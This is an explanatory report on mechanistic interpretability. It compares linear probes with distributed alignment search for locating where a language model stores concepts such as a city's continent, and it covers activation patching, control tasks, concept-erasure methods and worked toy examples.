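# Finding where a neural network stores a concept: training on swapped activations compared with linear probes

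## Activations, probes and swaps: the basic ideas

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers are unlabeled. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers stand for and how the network computes with them. If a network handles a concept correctly, such as the continent a city lies in or whether a noun is singular or plural, something inside it must differ between inputs where the concept differs. Much of the field's work tries to find what differs and where.

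Linear probes and distributed alignment search (DAS) are two trained methods for finding where a network stores a concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regressor that learns to predict the concept from the network's internal numbers. DAS, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for a portion of those numbers that researchers can swap between two inputs so that the network's answer changes as it should if the concept's value were swapped. Both methods return directions in the space of those numbers, but the directions may differ because a probe is trained to predict the concept, while DAS is trained to control the network's answer.

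### What a language model holds at each word

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. As it processes the text, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and token position.

The activations that matter most here are those of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. At each position, the stream starts as the embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the token, and every layer then adds its output. A layer takes its input from the stream by a linear operation, multiplying the numbers by weights and adding them up. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Only the attention heads,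 which are components inside each layer, carry information from one token's stream to another's. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, it has 4,096.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector of length one. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction, and is computed by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The simplest directions are the 4,096 axes, each of which picks out a single entry, but there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. So a search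 for a concept has to consider directions that combine many entries, each with a small weight.

Representing a concept may also take more than one direction. A set of k directions at right angles to each other spans a k-dimensional subspace. The projection of an activation onto the subspace is the part of the activation that lies within it, and subtracting the projection leaves the remainder. If W is the matrix whose rows are the k directions, written as unit vectors, the projection of an activation h is WᵀWh and the remainder is (I − WᵀW)h, where I is the identity matrix. The two add up to h.

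Probes and DAS both train on a frozen network, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. Ordinary training changes a network's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With a frozen network, gradient descent or a similar procedure adjusts only what the researcher has added, either the probe's own weights or the directions of the subspace. The result is therefore a finding about the network as it already was. A probe can learn from a file of saved activations without the layers that come after them, but DAS needs those layers because it runs the network through to its answer after each swap.

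### Paris, Tokyo and two different questions

A language model can complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe", and it can also give the city's country and language. It can do the same for Tokyo. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from cases like these, with 3,552 cities and six attributes for each (country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude). They tested Llama2-7B on a subset that the model answers well. They looked at the residual stream above the last token of the city's name, which for "Paris" is the fragment "is", because the model has probably gathered its information about the city by that point. The task is to find which part of that activation holds the continent, which holds the country and which holds the language.

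That could mean two things. One is whether the concept is decodable: can anyone read the continent from these numbers? For Llama2-7B the answer is yes. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations at layer 7 and tried them on cities that the classifiers had not met in training. They got the continent right 96% of the time, the country 78% and the language 60%. (The lower figures need not mean weaker storage. The data contain six continents but 158 countries and 159 languages, so a classifier has many more ways to go wrong.)

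The other question is whether the model uses that information, meaning whether its answer depends on this part of the activation. A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. One example is the residual stream at "Paris" after the last layer. The model computes its answer from the stream at "of", the last word of the prompt. Only attention heads move information between positions, and none come after the last layer, so changing the Paris activation at that point can't alter the answer. Yet a probe may still read the continent there, because information stays in the stream unless a layer removes it. At layer 7, the transformer's design allows the answer to depend on the Paris activation but doesn't guarantee it, so an experiment is needed to find out.

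Interpretability researchers broadly accept that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes this point and adds that the residual stream holds much information that never shows up in the model's next-token predictions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but caution researchers to consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. Sometimes presence is all that matters. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model that may store the speaker's identity. That is a privacy risk if someone could extract it, whether or not the model uses it.

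### Swapping the whole activation

The experiment that bears on use is a swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for the two cities goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the source, "Tokyo is a large city", and save the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" at some chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base, "Paris is in the continent of", and at the same layer overwrite the activation at the last token of "Paris" with the saved one.
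3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and look at the answer.

If the model now answers "Asia", the activation at the city's name helped cause that answer. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention or activation patching. Some authors also use "activation patching" for replacing activations with zeros or averages. This report treats the two names as synonyms, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes.

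The swap can still work even though the source sentence doesn't mention a continent, because the activation at "Tokyo" contains what the model has gathered about the city, not just what that sentence requires. For the same reason, the swap transfers more than the continent. If the base sentence is "People in Paris speak", the swap also brings in Tokyo's language, and the answer tends towards "Japanese". The table gives the expected answers if the activation at the city's name held everything the model uses.

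| Prompt about Paris | No swap | Whole activation from Tokyo | Only the continent part from Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks for the continent | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| asks for the country | France | Japan | France |
| asks for the language | French | Japanese | French |

A method must produce the result in the last column before we can say it has found where the model stores the continent. That column describes a French-speaking city in France that lies in Asia. No such city exists, but the model could represent one if it stored the continent separately from the country and language. If swapping the continent also changes the country or the language, that change is leakage.

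Huang and colleagues included the whole-activation swap in their benchmark as a baseline. It scored about 40 out of 100 on a measure that averages success in changing the target attribute with success in leaving the others alone. A swap that changed every attribute on every trial would score 50, so even swapping the complete activation often failed to produce the source's answer. They suggest this may be because the model spreads some of its information about a city across other tokens or layers.

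What a swap can reveal also depends on the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", whose activations reflect, among other things, that the sentence is in English, states a fact about a location, and is about the Colosseum. If the source prompt changes only the landmark, to the Louvre, a successful swap shows where the network represents the landmark. If the source is the same prompt in Italian, a successful swap would instead show where it represents the language. A positive result therefore concerns the difference between the two inputs, and it holds for prompts like those tested.

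To get from the second column of answers to the third, one swaps a projection in place of the whole activation. The model keeps the base's remainder and receives the source's projection:

new activation = (I − WᵀW) · base + WᵀW · source

Swapping along a single direction a means measuring how far the source and the base extend along a, then moving the base along a by the difference. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the base is Paris at (5, 0), the source is Tokyo at (5, 10), and the continent is stored along a = (0.6, 0.8). Paris extends 3 units along a, and Tokyo extends 11. Adding 8 units of a to the Paris activation gives (9.8, 6.4), which matches Tokyo along a and still matches Paris along the direction perpendicular to a. Swapping single entries could not have produced this result, because the first entry changed even though it was the same for both cities.

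Researchers often start with whole-vector swaps, which take little compute, to find the right place to train DAS. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), a study of how language models represent metaphorical and literal language, used these swaps to pick the token position that mattered most, then trained DAS on the activations there with the model's weights frozen.

### Two uses for a pair of inputs

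Probes and DAS can learn from the same pairs of sentences, which makes it easy to miss how differently they use them. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared the two on 29 linguistic tasks, in models of the Pythia family. One task concerns agreement between subject and verb:

- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

"The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the number of the subject. A probe receives the activation from the first sentence together with the label "is", and training adjusts its weights until it predicts such labels well. Arora and colleagues trained the probe on the base sentences alone, so it had no information about which sentences were paired. Careful pairing still improves the training set, because "senators" appears equally often with either label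 and so does not help predict the label.

DAS trains on pairs of inputs, a base and a source. If the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators", the training target is "are". That verb is wrong for the base, but right if the swap has carried over the plural from the source. Such a target is called a counterfactual label, and a base and a source that differ in the concept, together with this label, form a counterfactual pair. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the counterfactual label.

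A swap doesn't need a minimal pair, as long as the experimenter can work out the expected answer. The Paris and Tokyo sentences, for example, share hardly any words. A probe can also be tested with a swap. A probe with two classes gives a single direction, so Arora and colleagues could put that direction and the one from DAS into the same swap formula and compare how far each moved the model's answer.

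### Interchange intervention training, in two senses

The term "interchange intervention training" causes much confusion. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a way of changing a network. The researcher first writes a causal model, a small program or diagram that states which intermediate quantities should determine the output, and then chooses which part of the network should hold each quantity. Training makes corresponding swaps in the causal model and the network, and adjusts the network's weights until its answers after a swap match those of the causal model.

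Their smallest example computes a logical AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. The causal model stores each input in its own variable. The network has one hidden unit for each variable and answers "true" when the two units add up to more than 1. At first it gets all four possible inputs right but fails some of the swaps. For example, when the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), swapping the first variable leaves the causal model with "true" in both variables, so it answers "true". Swapping the first unit leaves the network with 0.45 from the source and 0.50 from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it answers "false". Over all 32 possible swaps, the network agrees with the causal model 81.25% of the time. One training update raises its main weights from 0.45 and 0.50 to about 0.50 and 0.55, and the agreement rises to 100%. Its answers on the four ordinary inputs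 don't change.

Geiger and colleagues adapted this kind of objective for DAS in 2023. DAS freezes the network and the causal model and trains only the alignment between them, meaning the choice of directions that count as holding each variable. A high IIA after DAS is therefore evidence about the network as the researcher found it. When the objective is used to train the network itself, a high IIA shows that the network now has the structure the researcher wanted, but gives no evidence about the network before training.

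The older sense is still in use. The software library *pyvene* (2024) supports interchange intervention training if the user turns on gradients for the model itself, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to build a causal structure into networks that forecast blood sugar for people with type 1 diabetes.

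## What a linear probe learns, and why it can pick the wrong direction

A linear probe predicts a concept with a weighted sum. It has one weight for each number in the activation, and its prediction is the sum of the numbers times their weights, plus a constant. Training chooses the weights and the constant that make the errors smallest on a set of labeled examples. In the simplest version the label y is a number, such as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the probe minimizes the average squared error:

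minimize, over w and b, the average of (y − w·h − b)²

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. The problem has an exact answer, known as the least-squares solution:

w = Σ⁻¹c

The vector c holds the covariance of each number in the activation with the label, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If both values of the concept are equally common, c is half the difference between the average activations of the +1 and −1 examples. The matrix Σ holds the covariances among the activation's numbers, with each number's variance on the diagonal. Multiplying c by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, lowers the weight of numbers that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. It also splits the weight among numbers that carry the same evidence, so that the probe doesn't count it twice.

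Both factors are computed from the activations and the labels, without using the network's answer or the weights of any later layer. Logistic regression classifiers have no such formula, but they too are trained only on activations and labels.

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compare this solution with the direction whose removal would change the network's output the most. To a first approximation, that direction depends on the output's gradient, meaning how much the output changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. The data determine the probe's direction, so the two coincide only if Σ⁻¹c happens to be the direction in which the gradients are largest on average. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that deep networks have no structural reason to meet this condition, and they measured an angle of nearly 90 degrees between the two directions on questions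 about dates. The measurement is better evidence than the argument, because training shapes both where a network writes information and where later layers read it, so some overlap would not be a coincidence.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose a model's activation at a city's name has only three numbers. The concepts are the city's country and its language, each with two equally common values, +1 and −1.

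- h1 is the country value plus random noise with a variance of 1. When a question asks for the country, the model's answer depends on whether h1 is positive or negative.
- h2 is the language value, without noise. The model uses its sign in the same way for language questions.
- h3 is a second copy of the country value, with noise of variance 0.01. No later layer reads it.

In each case below, a researcher trains a probe for the country and then swaps along the probe's direction. The base has −1 in every position and the source has +1. A good swap flips the answer to the country question and does not change the answer to the language question.

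Case 1 uses only h1 and h2. Country and language agree in 90% of the training examples, as they might if the researcher collected cities without choosing them carefully. The variance of h1 is 2, half of it from the country and half from the noise. The variance of h2 is 1, and the covariance between them is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The covariances with the label are c = (1, 0.8), and the solution is

w ≈ (0.265, 0.588)

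The probe gives the language more than twice the weight of the country. This weighting is right for predicting the country, because the sign of h2 matches the country 90% of the time and the sign of the noisy h1 matches it only about 84% of the time. But it is wrong for the swap. Swapping along w moves h1 by 1.09 and h2 by 2.41, taking the activation from (−1, −1) to (0.09, 1.41). The country answer only just flips, and the language answer flips too.

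In Case 2 the researcher balances the data with counterfactual pairs that change the country and hold the language fixed, so that each language appears equally often with each country. h2 then no longer varies with h1 or with the label, and the weights become (0.5, 0). The swap moves h1 by the full 2 and leaves h2 unchanged, so the leak disappears. This works only for the attributes that the researcher thought to balance. If country also correlated with city size, for example, the probe could still use city size.

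Case 3 keeps the balanced data and adds h3, a second copy of the country. The noise variance is 1 in h1 and 0.01 in h3, and the probe weights each copy in inverse proportion to its variance, so h3 gets 100 times the weight of h1. The probe explains 99% of the variation in the country label. But swapping along its direction moves h3 by about 2 and h1 by only 0.02, and the model still gives the base's country. Swapping h1 alone would have flipped the answer. More balancing wouldn't help, because h3 holds the country and no other concept. Balanced pairs remove the effect of correlated concepts, but they don't show which copy the model uses.

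### Control tasks

Researchers have developed several tools to check what a probe's accuracy means. One worry is that the probe itself has learned the task. If a word can be identified from its activation, a probe with enough weights could memorize a label for each word, and its accuracy would be weak evidence of how the network organizes the concept.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word one of the 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing which word has which tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates current transformers.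 A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore very weak evidence about ELMo.

Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 with almost no loss in accuracy. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because the probe can identify the word more easily from that layer.

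Random labels are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe based on prompts, which reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Judged by this gap, its selectivity, it would have been the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. That doubt seems right, since a random label that depends on the word is easy to learn from any activation in which the word's identity is prominent.

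More recent work designs controls for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, all 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

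Tests like these would not have caught the probes in Cases 1 and 3, which had nothing to do with memorization.

### Concepts that a network stores without needing them

Case 3 would matter little if networks rarely stored information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training networks on tasks for which a concept was useless. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the tense experiment, the researchers kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the trained networks for tense, using a separate set of sentences that included both tenses.

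Probes decoded tense about equally well whether or not the network's main task could have used it. With one architecture, the probe reached 82.79% on networks trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.93% on networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would have scored 50%. Results were similar for subject number and object number. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings, which already encoded linguistic knowledge. When the networks started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy on tense fell to about 60–64%, which was still above chance and about the same for both training sets.

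They also built an artificial task in which the network had to check whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. It had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers stored less of this useless information. These were small recurrent and bag-of-words networks, and the probes had a hidden layer, so the percentages don't carry over to linear probes on large transformers. But large transformers probably also store information that a given task doesn't need, since they have much more room for it.

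Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. A positive result shows only that something correlated with the concept is present, and a probe can't identify what it is.

### Erasing the concept

A more direct test is to remove the concept from the activation and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which turns probing into a method of removal:

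1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project the activations so that the directions the classifier relies on are gone.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied it to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Because any large change can harm a network, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

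Removing each word's grammatical relation took away 738 directions and cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. As a control, removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much, to 12.3%. The activations have only 768 numbers, so almost nothing survived in either case. The evidence for coarse parts of speech was better. Erasing them took away 264 directions and cut accuracy to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7%. When Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct part of speech back and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing concept accounted for the damage.

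Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe correctly predicted whether a word starts a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing, but erasing this information changed BERT's accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, the task it was built for, the same erasure lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Across all six concepts, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a concept and how much removing it lowered BERT's accuracy.

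*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why INLP removes so many directions. Each round removes the direction that is best for prediction, Σ⁻¹c, but for a regression probe, the direction whose removal makes the label unpredictable is c itself. In Case 1, the first probe explains 74% of the variation in the country. After the researcher removes its direction, (0.265, 0.588), a new probe still explains about 28%, and removing the new probe's direction too leaves nothing of the activation. Removing c = (1, 0.8) instead would have made the country unpredictable in one step.

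Ravfogel and colleagues therefore look for the best subspace to remove directly. Their method is a contest between a linear classifier with weights θ and a projection that deletes k directions, the rows of W:

min over θ, max over W: total prediction error of θ on (I − WᵀW)h

The classifier is trained to predict the concept from what remains, and the projection is trained to make that as hard as possible. For classification, no formula gives the solution, and the set of allowed projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method therefore searches a larger set that includes all such averages. It alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier and a gradient step on the projection that worsens the classifier's predictions, then moves the result back into the larger set. The researcher chooses k, the number of dimensions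 to remove, which is ideally the smallest number that keeps the classifier from predicting the concept.

Huang and colleagues call this method the relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) and put the learned W directly into the swap formula, though a version of DAS did better in their tests. RLAP's subspace still depends only on activations and labels, but it works better than an ordinary probe's direction in Case 3. RLAP must remove both copies of the country so that no linear classifier can recover it. With squared error, this gives equal weights on h1 and h3, and a swap along that direction flips the country answer. RLAP doesn't help with Case 1, where swapping along (1, 0.8) moves h1 by about 2.2 and h2 by about 1.8, and the language still changes.

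*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact solution for linear erasure. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation, which is the same as saying that c is zero. One half of the proof is short. For any linear classifier and any convex measure of error, the average error is at least what it would be if each activation were replaced by the average of its class. If those averages are all equal, the classifier has nothing to go on. The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change on average that brings this about. For a concept with two values its formula reduces to

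new h = h − c · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·c)

where μ is the average activation and w is the probe's solution Σ⁻¹c. It measures the activation along the probe's weights and subtracts along the covariance direction. With two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, it removes at most one direction.

With 18 part-of-speech tags, the method in *LEACE* erased the concept from BERT's activations by removing 17 directions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still didn't erase it. INLP had its largest effect on BERT's predictions at layer 6. The method in *LEACE* had little effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11, so INLP's effect at layer 6 may have come mostly from removing other information. *LEACE* also reports erasing part of speech at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text,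 while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, an increase about two and a half times as large, so a researcher who had used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

In Case 3, erasing the country with the *LEACE* formula subtracts it from both h1 and h3, and the model starts guessing on country questions. This correctly shows that the model depends on the country at this layer, but not which copy matters. In Case 1, the formula also subtracts from h2, because the language is correlated with the country. Accuracy on language questions drops from 100% to about 64%, and a researcher who measured only those questions would wrongly conclude that the model uses the country to answer them. Information stored in a nonlinear form survives linear erasure, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove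 that the concept is irrelevant. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that the guarantee applies to the data as a whole, so two groups can have equal averages overall and still have different averages within each class of the task.

### How reliable are probe-based interventions?

A researcher can also use a probe to change a concept's value instead of erasing it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree in number with the subject, "boy", and not with "keys".

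Canby and colleagues scored each intervention on two properties. Completeness measures how fully it changes or removes the subject's number, and selectivity measures how little it disturbs the other noun's number. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" to mean the gap between real and control accuracy.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low whenever either one is low. The researchers computed these scores with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, as in Case 2. The table gives results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

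| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | moves the activation to the other side of INLP's linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nudges the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the other value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | erases by repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLAP | erases by the contest described above | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

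Two other nonlinear methods scored 0.51. No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear ones did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the trade-off behind these figures. A more powerful intervention may change the concept more completely, but it can also do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to tell whether the network's behavior changed because of the concept or the damage.

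AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them is striking. Canby and colleagues suggest that changing a value has a natural counterpart in language, such as "boys" for "boy", whereas English has no nouns with their number erased. An erased activation may therefore be unlike any that the network or a validation probe has processed before. The low scores for erasure could thus partly reflect how the validation probes behave on unfamiliar activations.

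Case 3 shows another drawback of using a probe as the judge. A validation probe trained on those activations would also rely on h3, so it would rate the swap along the original probe's direction as complete, although the model's answer never changed. Canby and colleagues also checked BERT's own predictions, and the most reliable method, AlterRep, eliminated nearly all of BERT's accuracy on the verbs. But they ran that check only in the final layer, where BERT's word prediction is computed directly from the activation. For the earlier layers, the reliability scores depend only on the validation probes.

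## How distributed alignment search learns a subspace

A probe can find a copy of a concept that the network never uses, because the probe is trained without the network's later layers. DAS runs those layers after each swap and adjusts the subspace until the answer matches the counterfactual label.

### The steps in order

For example, in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks on a counting task. Each sequence contains some number of demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token, and the network must then output the same number of response tokens and stop. A researcher would look for a running count inside such a network as follows.

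1. State a causal model with a variable for the concept. One of the programs that Grant and colleagues tested has a variable called Count, which goes up by one at each demonstration token and down by one at each response token. The program stops when Count returns to zero.
2. Build pairs and work out their counterfactual labels. Suppose the base has two demonstration tokens and the source has five. If the program runs on the base but takes its Count from the source at the trigger, it outputs five response tokens. Five is the counterfactual label, and the program computes it, so nobody has to label anything by hand.
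3. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions k. Gradient descent can't make these choices, so researchers usually try several. (A later variant of DAS learns k as well.)
4. Run the network on both inputs and swap the part of the activation that lies in the subspace.
5. Let the remaining layers run and measure how far the answer is from the counterfactual label.
6. Send the error back through the frozen layers to the subspace, adjust it, and repeat with other pairs.
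7. Score the result on pairs that played no part in training.

Step 4 uses the swap formula from the first section, where the rows of W are the k directions:

h′ = (I − WᵀW) h_base + WᵀW h_source

W starts out random. The measure of error in step 5 is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expected answer. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The whole objective is therefore

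minimize, over W, the average of −log p(counterfactual label), with h′ in place of h_base

*The Geometry of Metaphor* uses a different loss, the network's score for the original answer minus its score for the expected one. Its training also alternates between swaps from literal to metaphorical sentences and swaps in the opposite direction, so the subspace has to encode both values of the concept.

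In the original version of DAS, Geiger and colleagues learned a full rotation instead of k vectors. An n × n orthogonal matrix converts the activations to new coordinates, the first k coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the inverse matrix converts the result back. This gives the same h′ as the formula above, where W is the first k rows of the rotation. The swap uses only those k rows, so learning all n is unnecessary. For two dimensions out of 512, the full rotation has about 262,000 entries and W has 1,024. Huang and colleagues therefore learned only the k vectors. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of rows, and one experiment can take the values of different variables from different sources.

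The rows of W must have length one and be orthogonal to each other, which makes WᵀW a projection. Without this requirement, the swap could stretch the source's contribution as well as insert it. Training enforces the requirement by using a parameterization of W that can only produce such matrices.

### What the gradient contains

For a single direction a, the swap adds a multiple of a to the base activation. Write d for the difference between the source and base activations, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, which backpropagation computes by working back from the answer through the later layers. Then

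h′ = h_base + (a·d) a

gradient for a = (a·d) g + (a·g) d

Each training step moves a against this gradient. The term containing g turns a towards changes in the activation that make the expected answer more likely, so the later layers influence the result. The formula for a probe, Σ⁻¹c, has nothing that corresponds to g. The other term moves a along the line of d, the difference between source and base, whether or not any later layer uses every entry of d. A learned subspace can therefore include parts of the activation that the network doesn't use.

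The starting point matters because the gradient vanishes if a is at right angles to both d and g, and in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any other direction. Geiger and colleagues note that the initialization affects which solution training reaches, so they ran each experiment three times from different random starts.

### A two-neuron example

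Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes a logical AND. It has two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. This value is 0.08 for the input [1,1] and negative for the other three inputs, so the network is always right.

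The causal model has one variable for each input. If the base is [0,1] and the source is [1,1], replacing the base's value for the first variable with the source's value makes both variables "true", so the causal model outputs "true".

Suppose the researcher guesses that neuron h1 holds the first input. The base activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activation is (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's h1 with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94). The output is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false", whereas the causal model gives "true". A researcher who looked only at individual neurons would conclude that the network doesn't implement the causal model.

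Suppose we swap along W = (0.94, 0.34), the direction that undoes the rotation. The base has a component of 0 along W and the source has a component of 1, matching the values of their first inputs. The swap therefore adds one unit of W to the base, giving (0.60, 1.28), and the output is 0.08, which is "true". The network has the right structure, but in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

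DAS has to find this direction by training. With two neurons, W is a single angle, where 0 degrees means swapping h1 alone. The table gives the network's output at four angles for two swaps of the first input. Both swaps should yield "true", meaning an output above zero.

| Angle of W | Source [1,1] into base [0,1] | Source [1,0] into base [1,1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
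| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

Training only on the pair in the middle column would turn W too far, because the output for that pair keeps rising until about 32 degrees. The pair in the last column prevents this. Its source and base agree on the first input, so the swap shouldn't change the answer, but beyond about 23 degrees W also starts to carry over the second input and the answer flips to "false". Pairs that should leave the answer unchanged are therefore as useful for training as pairs that should change it.

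There are 32 possible swaps, counting every base, every source and both variables. After the network's activations are rotated back by 20 degrees, all 32 swaps give the causal model's answer, so the IIA is 100%. Swapping raw neurons gives the right answer in 30 cases (94%), even though they are the wrong subspaces. A swap that did nothing would be right in 24 cases (75%), because in most pairs the expected answer is the same as the base's. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a useless subspace would score on the same pairs.

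A perfect score doesn't determine the direction exactly. Any angle from about 14 to 23 degrees gets all 32 swaps right, because the network's output only has to be on the correct side of zero.

### Equality between pairs

Geiger and colleagues then tried DAS on networks that had learned a task. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true", and (A, B, C, C) is "false". Each object is a random vector. A small three-layer feed-forward network learned the task perfectly from 1.92 million examples, and it also gave correct answers for objects that were not in its training data.

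The obvious program for the task first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. Another computes only the left equality in advance, and a third carries the first object's identity forward and makes all the comparisons in the last step. All three give the right answer on every input, so the network's ordinary answers aren't enough to tell them apart. But their counterfactual labels differ, so DAS can test each one.

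For each program, Geiger and colleagues trained rotations on 640,000 pairs, balanced between the two answers so that chance is about 50%. They compared the result with two searches restricted to neurons. The brute-force search tried groups of neighboring neurons, and the other replaced the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons to variables. The table gives the IIA for the network's first layer. For DAS, it gives the best result across the sizes they tried.

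| Variables in the causal model | DAS | Brute-force search | Nearest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

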